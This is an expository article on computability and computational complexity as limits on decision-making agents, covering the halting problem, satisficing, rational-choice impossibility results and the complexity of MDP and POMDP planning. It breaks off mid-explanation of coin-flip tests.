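# Computational limits on agents that decide by heuristic search

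## What makes a decision uncomputable or intractable?

Economists and computer scientists both use "agent" to mean anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a shopper, a chess program, or software built around a language model. Textbook theories of rational choice describe an ideal agent that surveys every option and takes the best one. Real agents have limited time and memory, so they mostly search with rules of thumb and stop at an option that is good enough.

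Computability theory, which began in the 1930s, studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer at all. Computational complexity theory, which developed in the 1960s as computers became common, studies how much time and memory the answers require. Researchers in these fields have proved that no procedure can solve certain problems and, usually on an unproved assumption, that no fast procedure can solve others. Some of these problems closely resemble the choices that agents face. Whether the proofs matter to an agent that doesn't try to find the best action depends on exactly what they rule out.

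### Two meanings of "decision problem"

"Decision problem" is used here in the logician's sense, to mean a class of yes-or-no questions that one procedure should answer. For example, "Is this whole number prime?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. Economists use the same term for a situation in which an agent has to choose, which is called a *choice problem* here.

A problem can be undecidable only if a single procedure must answer infinitely many instances. Any single yes-or-no question is decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A robot that chooses once faces one instance, so a theorem about the whole class of instances is relevant to the robot only to the extent that its designer wanted a procedure that works for all of them.

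We can turn a choice problem into a decision problem by setting a threshold. Instead of asking "Which route is cheapest?", we ask "Is there a route that costs at most 40 euros?" Anyone who can find the cheapest route and add up its cost can immediately answer the second question. So if the yes-or-no question is hard, finding the cheapest route is at least as hard.

### Turing's machine

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a clerk could follow without any insight. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) made this idea precise by describing a machine with a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the scanned symbol together determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square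 left or right, and which condition it enters next. A table of such rules is a program. Turing's first example uses four conditions and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end.

Turing argued that his simple machine captures everything that "mechanical" means by considering a person computing on squared paper. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind, and shifts attention only a bounded distance at each step, so a machine can carry out the same computation. Turing admitted that arguments of this kind are "appeals to intuition". Stronger support came when several quite different definitions of computability, proposed by mathematicians in the same years, all turned out to be equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts. The belief that these definitions cover everything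 that is computable in principle is called the Church–Turing thesis.

Turing also showed how to write any machine's table as a string of symbols, and designed a universal machine that reads such a string and prints what the described machine would print. Programs can therefore take other programs as input.

### The halting problem

No general test can determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Strachey (1965) gave a proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had explained one to him in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten it.

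Suppose a test T takes the text of any program R and always correctly outputs "yes" if R eventually stops and "no" if R runs forever. We can then write a program P that applies T to P's own text, loops forever if T outputs "yes", and stops if T outputs "no". T is wrong about P in both cases, so no such T exists. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a computer program through a formal version of this argument, which the program checked step by step.

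The proof holds however much time or memory T uses, so faster hardware does not help. It applies only if T answers correctly for every program, and weaker tests exist. One such test runs R and reports "yes" if R stops, which gives the right answer for every program that halts and no answer for the rest. The proof also does not rule out a test that answers correctly for nearly all the programs people write, because the P on which a given T fails may be a program nobody would want to run.

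The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on unbounded memory. A program with 100 bits of memory in all, including the record of its place in its own instructions, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations. If it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such programs, but deciding it this way can take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps.

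### Answers that settle without notice

Procedures can solve more problems if they don't have to indicate when an answer is final. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considered procedures that may switch between "yes" and "no" any finite number of times, provided that the last answer is right. Such a procedure can solve the halting problem by printing "no", running the program, and switching to "yes" if the program stops. It never needs more than one correction, but an observer who has seen "no" for a year still cannot tell whether the answer will change.

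A quantity is *limit computable* if some algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it. The paper *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes this from two easier cases. A program can compute an estimable quantity, such as pi, to within any margin of error the user chooses. A program can approach a lower semicomputable quantity from below. One example is the probability that a program written by coin flips will halt, which an algorithm can approach by running all programs side by side and adding up the probabilities of those that have halted so far. The total never falls and converges to the right value, but no program can work out in general how much is still missing. The guesses for a quantity that is merely limit computable may both rise and fall, and the error at any moment is again unknown.

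The arithmetical hierarchy ranks undecidable questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" in front of a condition a machine can check. "There is a step at which program R stops" has a single "there is" and belongs to the level Σ₁. Its negation, "at every step R is still running", belongs to Π₁. Statements of the form "there is an *a* such that for every *b* ..." belong to Σ₂, and those of the form "for every *a* there is a *b* such that ..." belong to Π₂. Putnam proved that trial-and-error procedures can settle exactly the questions that have both a Σ₂ form and a Π₂ form.

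Turing's own 1936 argument was about a harder question, whether a machine goes on printing figures forever. This is a Π₂ question: for every *n*, is there a step at which the machine prints its *n*th figure? No computable sequence of guesses settles correctly on all such questions, and a variant of Strachey's trick shows why. Suppose a machine repeatedly consults the guesser about itself. It prints one more figure whenever the current guess is "it will print only finitely many figures" and prints nothing whenever the guess is "infinitely many", so whichever answer the guesses settle on is wrong.

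In *On the Computability of AIXI*, a paper on an idealised learning agent, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a limit-computing program as an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any point to give a provisional answer. They note that limit computability is the highest level of the hierarchy that an ordinary Turing machine can approach, and argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be useful in practical research. That seems a fair minimum, but it is a weak one, because the program may take longer than the age of the universe to settle on its final answer and gives no signal when it has.

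### When the answer exists but costs too much

Most questions people put to computers are computable, and the difficulty is how much computation they require. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, credits Alan Cobham with arguing in 1965 that difficulty is a property of the function being computed, just as uncomputability is. A better machine computes the function sooner, but the time required still grows with the size of the input in the same way.

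A problem is usually considered tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. An algorithm that takes about *n*² steps on an input of size *n* needs about 10,000 steps when *n* is 100, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps doubles its work with every extra unit of input. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find.

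The standard example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. An instance is a formula built from variables that are either true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, a paper whose theorems concern rational choice itself, gives a small instance with three variables:

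(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₃ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and all five clauses must be true at once. The three variables have eight possible assignments, few enough to check by hand.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| true | true | false | x₃ ∨ ¬x₁ |
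| true | false | true | x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| true | false | false | x₃ ∨ ¬x₁ |
| false | true | true | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ |
| false | true | false | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ |
| false | false | true | x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| false | false | false | x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ |

The formula is false in every row, so it is unsatisfiable. A truth table for 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all.

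We can decide this formula without filling in the table, however. The three short clauses amount to "if x₂ then x₁", "if x₃ then x₂" and "if x₁ then x₃", which force all three variables to take the same value. The first clause forbids all false and the last forbids all true, so no assignment satisfies the formula. If P equals NP, some polynomial-time algorithm finds the answer for every formula. Most researchers believe that P is strictly smaller than NP, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this conjecture among the field's open problems.

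### Reductions, and the classes above P

Without a proof that SAT is slow, complexity theorists compare problems with one another. Their tool is the reduction, a mechanical translation of one problem into another. Velupillai's formula shows how it works. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace ¬x by 1 − x, and require each clause to add up to at least 1:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- x₁ + (1 − x₂) ≥ 1
- x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1
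- x₃ + (1 − x₁) ≥ 1
- (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1

The five inequalities have a solution with every variable equal to 0 or 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for solving inequalities in whole numbers would therefore also solve SAT quickly, so solving them is at least as hard as SAT.

We can turn this into what economists call an optimisation problem by replacing the 1 on the right of the top inequality with *y* and asking for the largest possible *y*. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the maximum is at least 1. Here the other four inequalities force every variable to 0, so the maximum is 0. If the variables may take fractional values, the maximum rises to 2, with each variable at two-thirds, and algorithms for such fractional problems run in polynomial time. Requiring whole numbers makes the problem hard in general, and many practical choices require them,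 such as how many bridges to build.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Cook's theorem states that SAT is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists if P differs from NP. Calling a problem intractable usually assumes that P differs from NP, and it refers to the worst case, the hardest instances of each size. An NP-hard problem can still have many easy instances, such as the five-clause formula.

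PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. SAT belongs to it, because a machine can check the truth table one row at a time and reuse the memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE are *PSPACE-complete*. A typical one turns SAT into a game in which two players take turns setting the variables, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. The problem is to decide whether the player who moves first can force a win. Planning against an opponent or against chance tends to have this structure, because a plan must include a response to whatever happens. Mathematicians have not yet proved even that PSPACE is larger than P.

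### Satisficing and heuristic search

Beginning in the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that people *satisfice* instead of finding the best option. They set a standard, look at options as they come up, and take the first that meets it. This standard, or aspiration level, rises with success and falls with disappointment (Kao, 2013, *Studies in Classical Behavioural Economics*).

Simon and Allen Newell developed a theory of problem solving as search. In Kao's summary, their problem solver works in a *problem space*, which consists of states of knowledge, operators that produce new states from old ones, a starting state and a set of desired states. In chess, these would be the positions, the legal moves, the opening position and checkmate. A problem space is usually enormous, its solutions are scattered, and each search step takes effort. The problem solver therefore relies on heuristics, which are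 rules of thumb for choosing which branch to try next, such as a route planner's preference for roads that lead towards the destination. In computer search, "heuristic" often has a narrower meaning, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, such as the straight-line distance to the route planner's destination.

Each row of the table breaks exactly one clause of the five-clause formula, so the difficulty of the search depends on how many clauses the searcher requires. A searcher who accepts four can stop at the first row tried, whichever it is, but one who requires all five will never succeed and can learn this only by trying every row or finding the argument about equal values.

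A heuristic that runs on a computer is still an algorithm, and Velupillai insists that heuristics cannot get past Turing's limits. Strachey's proof supports him. If a heuristic test for halting gives an answer for every program, it is a candidate for Strachey's T, and its answer is wrong for some program P. But the proof only rules out a test that always gives the right answer, and a busy agent may not need that guarantee.

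### Simon's four boundaries

In a letter to Velupillai on 25 May 2000 about Velupillai's book *Computable Economics*, Simon described the limits on decision-making as a series of nested boundaries. The outermost is Turing computability. Simon considered a theory irrelevant to any useful definition of human rationality if it needs people to do more than a Turing machine can. The next boundary is worst-case complexity, since neither people nor computers will find exact solutions to large problems in hard domains. Simon thought this boundary still lay far beyond what either can manage in practice. Average-case complexity, the computation needed for typical instances, comes closer to real conditions, though he knew of few results about it apart from some of Michael Rabin's. The innermost boundary is empirical, and researchers find it through experiments and observations of how much complexity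 people handle, with and without their computers, and what they do about problems that are too much for them.

Velupillai holds that the boundaries are set by the problem and not by the solver's architecture alone. This fits computability and worst-case complexity well, and it fits average-case complexity once someone has defined which instances are typical. The empirical boundary depends at least partly on the agent, because it shifts with practice and better tools.

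Simon studied decisions that are too complex for people to handle exactly. He wrote that people spend most of their lives on such decisions and get by through satisficing, recognising what they have met before, and heuristic search.

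## Is rational choice itself computable?

The ideal agent of economics has a preference order, which ranks all options from better to worse, and picks the highest-ranked option on any menu. A program can do this for five flavours of ice cream by storing the ranking as a list. Economists and logicians have proved that machines cannot choose rationally in certain settings, but their proofs depend on features that this small menu lacks, such as infinitely many options, options that arrive one at a time, or options whose values take work to calculate.

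### More options than the machine can remember

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. *An Impossibility Result Concerning the Theory of Decision-Making* (Kramer, 1967) proved that no such machine can choose rationally from an infinite stock of options. *Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981) restates the theorem and its assumptions. Each option has a name spelled in a finite alphabet, a menu is a finite set of options written as a string of names, and the agent has a preference between any two options. Under these assumptions, no finite automaton can print the name of the best option for every menu.

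A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the machine reads two names once, from left to right, and then outputs "first" or "second". It has finitely many states but infinitely many names might come first, so infinitely many names must leave it in the same state. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be three of these names, where *a* is better than *c* and *c* is better than *b*. The machine is in the same state after reading *a* as after reading *b*, so if *c* comes next, it gives the same output in both cases. But the correct output is "first" for *a* and *c*, and "second" for *b* and *c*. Kramer's machine can also move back and forth along its input, which makes the full proof longer.

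This is a limit on the agent's memory. By the same argument, no finite automaton can pick the larger of two whole numbers of arbitrary length, which a Turing machine does easily. Strictly speaking, every physical computer is a finite automaton, but it fails at this task only when the numbers are too long for its memory. Lewis called the theorem's implications "less than definitive", partly because finite automata are so weak.

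### Options that have not yet appeared

In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) study choice from an infinite sequence of items drawn from a finite set of options, as a job seeker might receive offers. They call a decision rule computable if some Turing machine, reading item by item, stops on every possible sequence and outputs the rule's choice. Preference maximisation, which chooses the best item anywhere in the sequence, is not computable in this sense. Suppose *x* is better than *y*, and a machine is reading a sequence that contains only *y*. If it stops after 1,000 items and answers *y*, it will also answer *y* when the next item would have been *x*, which is wrong. The same is true of any other stopping point, so a machine that is right about every other sequence can never stop on this one.

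More computing power would not help, because the machine lacks information about later items. The result also depends on requiring the machine to stop on *every* sequence. If each item is an independent draw with some fixed chance of being *x*, a machine that waits for *x* will stop with probability one. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee note that the best strategy in a standard model of job search is likewise to wait for a wage above a cut-off, and that the sequences on which the wait never ends together have probability zero. They still require a decision on every sequence, because waiting forever may cost too much or the searcher may not understand the environment well enough to rely on these probabilities.

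A finite automaton can carry out any computable choice rule that always stops. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that such a rule has a fixed limit *k* and reads at most *k* items of any sequence. If there were no such limit, then, because there are only finitely many options, at least one would have to begin sequences on which the rule stops arbitrarily late. Some option would have to follow it in sequences with the same property, and so on. Together, these options would form an infinite sequence on which the rule never stops, which is a contradiction. The automaton can therefore use one state for each possible string of up to *k* items, so a Turing machine's unlimited tape gives no advantage.

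One rule they study is a form of satisficing. The agent takes the first item at least as good as a threshold option or, if none of the first *k* items qualifies, the best of those *k*. When the threshold is the best option of all, the rule picks the best of the first *k* items. Maximisation within a limited span of attention is therefore a special case of this rule, and it is computable.

### Options whose values take work to calculate

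Lewis extended Kramer's question from finite automata to Turing machines. His options are the bundles of goods in ordinary consumer theory, where quantities are real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so he names each quantity by a program that computes it to any desired accuracy. He assumes that programs can decide which names belong to a menu and can compute a numerical score that agrees with the agent's preferences. He concludes that no program can decide which choices go with which menus across a suitably rich list of menus. In his terms, rational choice has a computable representation but no computable realisation. Lewis (1985) returned to the subject in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions*.

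Lewis's 1981 proof depends heavily on the fact that no algorithm can tell from a program's text whether the program computes a number in a given interval. This makes it hard to recognise the options, even before ranking them. One step in the proof also looks doubtful. Lewis derives from earlier results that a program can decide which options belong to the choices from finitely many menus, then reaches his contradiction by arguing that no program can. The contradiction may therefore come from how he codes the options rather than from rational choice.

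A smaller example isolates the difficulty of comparing values. Let *p* be any program. Option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 1 + *x*, where *x* depends on what *p* does:

- If *p* halts at step *t* with output 1, then *x* = 2⁻ᵗ.
- If *p* halts at step *t* with output 0, then *x* = −2⁻ᵗ.
- If *p* never halts, or halts with some other output, then *x* = 0.

We can compute *x* to within 2⁻ⁿ by running *p* for *n* steps. If *p* has halted by then, we know *x* exactly, and if it hasn't, 0 is within 2⁻ⁿ of *x*. Both values are therefore computable to any accuracy we choose.

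Now suppose a program C reads the text of any *p* and always names a best option. It must name B whenever *p* outputs 1 and A whenever *p* outputs 0, and it may name either when the two are equal. We could then write a program *q* that runs C on *q*'s own text, outputs 0 if C names B, and outputs 1 if C names A. C would be wrong about *q* in both cases, because B is worth less than A if C names B and more than A if C names A. So no such C exists. Logicians call the programs that output 1 and the programs that output 0 *recursively inseparable*, meaning that no algorithm can sort all programs into two groups with every program that outputs 1 in one group and every program that outputs 0 in the other.

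Even a choice between two options is therefore uncomputable in general, although each option's value is computable and ties may be broken either way. But the wrong choice loses very little value, because *q* has to run C before it outputs anything and so halts no sooner than C does. If C runs for 1,000 steps, choosing the wrong option loses at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

A chooser that tolerates a small error avoids the problem. Suppose it accepts a loss of up to a thousandth. It runs *p* for nine steps. If *p* has halted by then, the chooser knows *x* and picks the better option. Otherwise *x* is at most 2⁻¹⁰ in size, which is less than a thousandth, so either option is acceptable.

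The same method works for any finite set of options with computable values. To lose at most ε, the chooser estimates every value to within ε/2 and takes the option with the highest estimate. The best option's estimate is at most ε/2 too low and the chosen option's is at most ε/2 too high, so the chosen option falls short of the best by at most ε. This takes finitely many steps, but there may be a great many if the programs that compute the values are slow.

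The method needs the tolerance because a satisficer who accepts B if and only if it is worth at least 1 has to separate the same two groups of programs, which no algorithm can do. The method also needs values with a known margin of error, which is why an ε-optimal version of AIXI, the idealised learning agent that Leike and Hutter studied, is only limit computable.

### Is optimising a special case of satisficing?

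Velupillai makes a much broader claim than Bhardwaj and Chatterjee do for their satisficing rule. He holds that satisficing by a boundedly rational agent is the general problem, and that the textbook model of rational choice, which Simon called "Olympian", is a special and uninteresting case. His main argument is an analogy with optimisation under linear inequalities, where he treats the harder, whole-number version as more general than the version that allows fractions. He then restates optimisation using two Turing machines, one that decides whether a candidate solution meets the constraints and one that computes its objective value.

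A harder problem isn't necessarily more general, though. The whole-number version is the fractional one with an added restriction. Threshold questions and optimisation are also closely matched in difficulty. If the lowest cost is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, ten questions of the form "Is there a solution that costs at most *c*?" are enough to find it, because each answer halves the range. Satisficing is more general because the agent may set its standard anywhere, including at the maximum. But the resulting problems range from trivial to extremely hard, so we can't infer from its generality how hard a particular agent's standard is to meet.

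Velupillai also states four theorems about rational choice, without writing out proofs in his paper. Several of them concern dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. A system is *computation universal* if it can simulate any Turing machine, given the right starting state.

| Claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| The process of rational choice is formally equivalent to the computation of a suitably programmed universal Turing machine. | "By construction", with a reference to his book *Computable Economics* |
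| Only computation-universal systems are consistent with rationality as economists understand it. | A reference to the same book |
| No path of a computation-universal system has anything to do with Olympian optimisation in any "useful sense". | A reference to another work |
| Boundedly rational choice is capable of computation universality. | "An immediate consequence" of the preceding definitions and theorems |

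Velupillai's later papers differ on how far he has shown that satisficing is more general. Velupillai (2011), in *Computable and Dynamical Systems Foundations of Bounded Rationality and Satisficing*, offers "some small first steps" towards a formal demonstration. Velupillai and Kao (2013), in *Computable and Computational Complexity Theoretic Bases for Herbert Simon's Cognitive Behavioural Economics*, describe the claim as demonstrated.

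If the first theorem in the table means that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure by which an agent chooses, then it is plausible, and it follows from the Church–Turing thesis when the procedure is mechanical. But it only puts an upper limit on what the procedure can compute. For example, a universal Turing machine can carry out a thermostat's rule for switching on the heating, but that doesn't make the thermostat universal.

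The second theorem needs the converse, that rational choice requires universality. If picking the best of the first *k* items counts as rational choice, a finite automaton that does this is a counterexample, since no finite automaton is universal. The third theorem is hard to assess because the paper doesn't define "useful sense". A universal machine that runs a program to compare ten routes and prints the shortest is optimising in the ordinary sense.

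The universality shown by the fourth theorem does not imply that a boundedly rational agent's choices are undecidable. A laptop with unlimited memory could simulate any computation, and no algorithm can predict, for every program it might run, whether the program will ever print "yes", because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But if the laptop is running a chess program that always moves within ten seconds, anyone can find out its next move by running the program for ten seconds. The undecidable question is about all programs with no time limit, so it does not make the next choice of an agent that runs one program to a deadline undecidable.

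### Preferences that an agent can maximise quickly

A choice can be computable and still take centuries to compute. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which preferences an agent can maximise in polynomial time. His agent makes many decisions at once under uncertainty, as an investor does when choosing among versions of many different assets. He calls the agent rational if it maximises *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes. The input is a description of the menu, which can be far shorter than a list of every combination. For example, thirty assets with two versions each take 60 entries to list but form over a billion portfolios.

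Camara's first theorem applies to symmetric preferences, where income from one asset is as good as income from another. If P differs from NP, an agent with such preferences can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if its utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. The agent can then make each decision without considering the others, which psychologists call *narrow choice bracketing*. An investor who cares only about total income meets this condition only if they are indifferent to risk.

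Turning any SAT formula into an investment problem shows where the difficulty comes from. Each clause becomes one of several equally likely states of the world. For each variable, the investor must choose between two assets. The "true" asset pays 1 in the states whose clauses contain the variable itself, and the "false" asset pays 1 in the states whose clauses contain its negation. Each portfolio then corresponds to one assignment of truth values, and it pays at least 1 in a state exactly when the assignment makes that state's clause true.

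Now suppose the investor has no use for income above 1, so utility equals total income up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Expected utility is then the fraction of clauses that the assignment makes true, and the best portfolio has expected utility 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An investor who could always find the best portfolio in polynomial time could therefore solve SAT in polynomial time. The cap makes the problem hard because a second asset that pays in the same state adds nothing, so the value of each choice depends on the others. Without the cap, the investor could take whichever version of each asset pays in more states.

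A quick heuristic for this investor is to compare the all-true portfolio with the all-false one and take the better. Every clause contains a plain or negated variable, so at least one of the two portfolios makes it true. The better portfolio therefore makes at least half the clauses true and earns at least half the highest possible expected utility.

When preferences aren't symmetric, Camara finds that an agent can choose tractably even when decisions interact in some ways. A consumer choosing a home, sunscreen and a winter coat can plan the sunscreen and the coat separately for each possible location, then pick the location. Camara calls this *dynamic choice bracketing*. It works for utility functions he calls Hadwiger separable, after a measure of how densely a network is connected. Here the network links decisions that affect one another. He proves that these are the only utility functions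 an agent can maximise tractably. The proof assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, roughly that SAT takes exponential time even for machines given advice prepared in advance for each input length.

For many goals that don't separate in this way, Camara proves that no tractable agent can both behave as an expected-utility maximiser and guarantee itself any fixed fraction of the best achievable result. The proof again assumes that prepared advice does not make NP-complete problems easy. Tractable approximation methods can guarantee a fraction such as a half, but the resulting choices break the axioms of expected utility, so an observer who knew only those axioms would judge the agent irrational. Choices that look inconsistent may therefore be evidence that an agent with limited time is using a good heuristic.

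These results all concern choice across a range of menus. Camara points out that tractability places no restriction on what an agent chooses from a single menu, since the agent could have memorised the best option. The agent could likewise have memorised the best options for any finite list of menus. He also cites a 2011 result by Echenique and colleagues that if any preferences can explain a finite record of a consumer's purchases, some tractable preferences can too. Such a record therefore cannot show that a consumer is maximising something intractable.

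Camara (2023) distinguishes tractable choice, which concerns what people can do, from boundedly rational choice, which concerns what they will do when a problem is intractable. Economists have no agreed model of boundedly rational choice.

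## Which planning problems have no algorithm, and which have only slow ones?

A planning agent chooses a sequence of actions in which each action changes what it can do next, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Some planning problems still have fast algorithms, while others have only slow ones or none at all, depending mainly on what the agent can see and how far ahead it has to look.

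### Planning in a fully observed world

The standard model of planning under uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. The agent knows these probabilities and always sees which state it is in. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far.

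*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, uses the example of a child building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. If the child has time for only two actions, building straight away and trying again after a failure is better than digging first and then building, because it succeeds with probability ¼ + ¾ × ¼ = 7/16 rather than ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8.

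This backward calculation, known as value iteration, visits each state once per step, so the planner never has to list all the courses of action. If there is no deadline, the planner can treat the best chance of success from each state as an unknown in a set of linear inequalities. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) notes that this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best chance of reaching a goal. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether a good enough policy exists is among the hardest problems in P.

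### Short descriptions of huge worlds

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of a description that lists every state, which planners rarely have. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in 1999) describes an office robot whose world has six features. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab have five possible values each, and the other four features are yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. This makes 400 states, and adding ten more yes-or-no features would raise the number to 409,600.

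The early planning language STRIPS describes a world in this compact way. A state is a set of facts that are true or false, and each action has conditions under which the agent can take it and fixed, non-random effects on the facts. If the description listed every state, finding a plan would be as easy as finding a route on a map. In the compact form, a few lines can describe a problem whose only solution is very long. For example, let 30 facts stand for the digits of a binary number. The *i*th action is available when the *i*th digit is 0 and all lower digits are 1, and it sets the *i*th digit to 1 and the lower ones to 0. Only one action is available at a time, and it adds one to the number. Getting from all zeros to all ones therefore takes 2³⁰ − 1 steps, or more than a billion.

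Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. A program can decide this with little memory even when the plan is too long to store. To find out whether a plan of at most 1,024 steps leads from state *s* to state *g*, it tries every state *m* as a halfway point and checks whether 512 steps are enough to get from *s* to *m*, and then from *m* to *g*. It checks each half by halving again, and reuses the first half's memory for the second. The problem is among the hardest in PSPACE because STRIPS can imitate any Turing machine with a limited tape. Each pairing of a tape square with a possible symbol has its own fact, and each rule in the machine's table becomes a group of actions.

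Adding chance makes compactly described problems even harder. Littman and colleagues report that deciding whether a good enough plan exists in a compactly described MDP is EXP-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Unlike SAT, this problem is proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm. If plans are limited to polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

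Littman and colleagues point out that knowing a plan exists is of little use if the plan is too large to write down, so they studied plans of polynomial size. Even then, working out how likely a given sequence of actions is to succeed can be hard, because the planner must add up the probabilities of exponentially many outcomes. Searching for a good sequence combines this difficulty with that of SAT.

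### Acting without seeing the state

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. A standard small example has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The agent may listen as often as it likes before it opens a door, and each time it locates the tiger's growl correctly with probability, say, 85%. After one growl on the left, the agent should be 85% sure that the tiger is there, after two 97%, and after three 99.5%.

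These probabilities form the agent's *belief*. Boutilier and colleagues explain that the belief sums up everything useful in the agent's history, so we can treat a POMDP as a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the linear inequalities used to solve a finite MDP would become infinite in number.

With a deadline, the planner can still work through every possible history. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, credit Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis with proving in 1987 that deciding whether a policy can earn a given total reward by a deadline is PSPACE-complete. This holds even when the problem's description lists every state, provided the number of steps before the deadline is no greater than the length of the description.

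A variant of the game version of SAT shows that the difficulty comes from hidden information. Coin flips that the agent can see replace the opponent, and one clause is picked at random before play starts and kept secret from the agent. The agent wins if that clause ends up true. To win with certainty, it needs a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins land, and such a strategy exists exactly when the first player can force a win in the original game. Yet the state only has to record the secret clause, whether it is true yet and which variable comes next, so a game with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs roughly 80,000 states. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to make that one clause true, and planning would be easy.

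### No deadline, no algorithm

Without a deadline, even finding out how well the agent can do is impossible in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that it is undecidable whether a planning problem has a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. They adapted an earlier result about *probabilistic finite automata*, which resemble Kramer's machines except that each letter sends the automaton to its next state at random, with fixed probabilities. An automaton therefore accepts each word with some probability, and no algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold, whether some word has an acceptance probability above the threshold.

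To translate the automaton into a planning problem, we turn its letters into actions and its states into hidden states of the world, and the agent observes nothing. We add one action, "stop", which leads to the goal from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other. A plan is a word followed by "stop", and its chance of success is the word's acceptance probability. We could therefore use any algorithm for the planning question to answer the question about automata.

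Tolerating errors doesn't help here, although it made choosing between finitely many options with computable values easy. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) states a stronger result. For any ε between 0 and ½, no algorithm can always tell whether some word has an acceptance probability of at least 1 − ε or every word has one of at most ε, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. It follows that no algorithm can estimate the best chance of success with a guaranteed error smaller than ½, which a planner can already guarantee by always guessing ½.

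This stronger result holds even though the automaton has only finitely many states, because random transitions let a machine with a small memory check records of unlimited length. Suppose we want to know whether a program R halts. We can rewrite any program so that it keeps all its data in two whole numbers and changes each by at most one per step. We then set up a planning problem in which the agent's actions spell out a record of R's run that ends with R halting, with each number written as a row of marks. The environment can easily check that each step in the record follows the right instruction, but it has too little memory to count long rows, so it cannot check directly that the numbers carry over correctly from one step to the next.

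Coin flips solve this problem. Take a row of *m* marks and a later row of *n* marks that should be equally long, after allowing for any change the instruction makes. The environment can run either of two tests:

- The *match test* flips one coin for every mark in both rows and succeeds if all of them land heads. Its probability of success is 2^−(m+n).
- The *mismatch test* picks one of the two rows at random, flips two coins for every mark in it and succeeds if all of them land heads. Its probability of success is (4^−m + 4^−n)/2.

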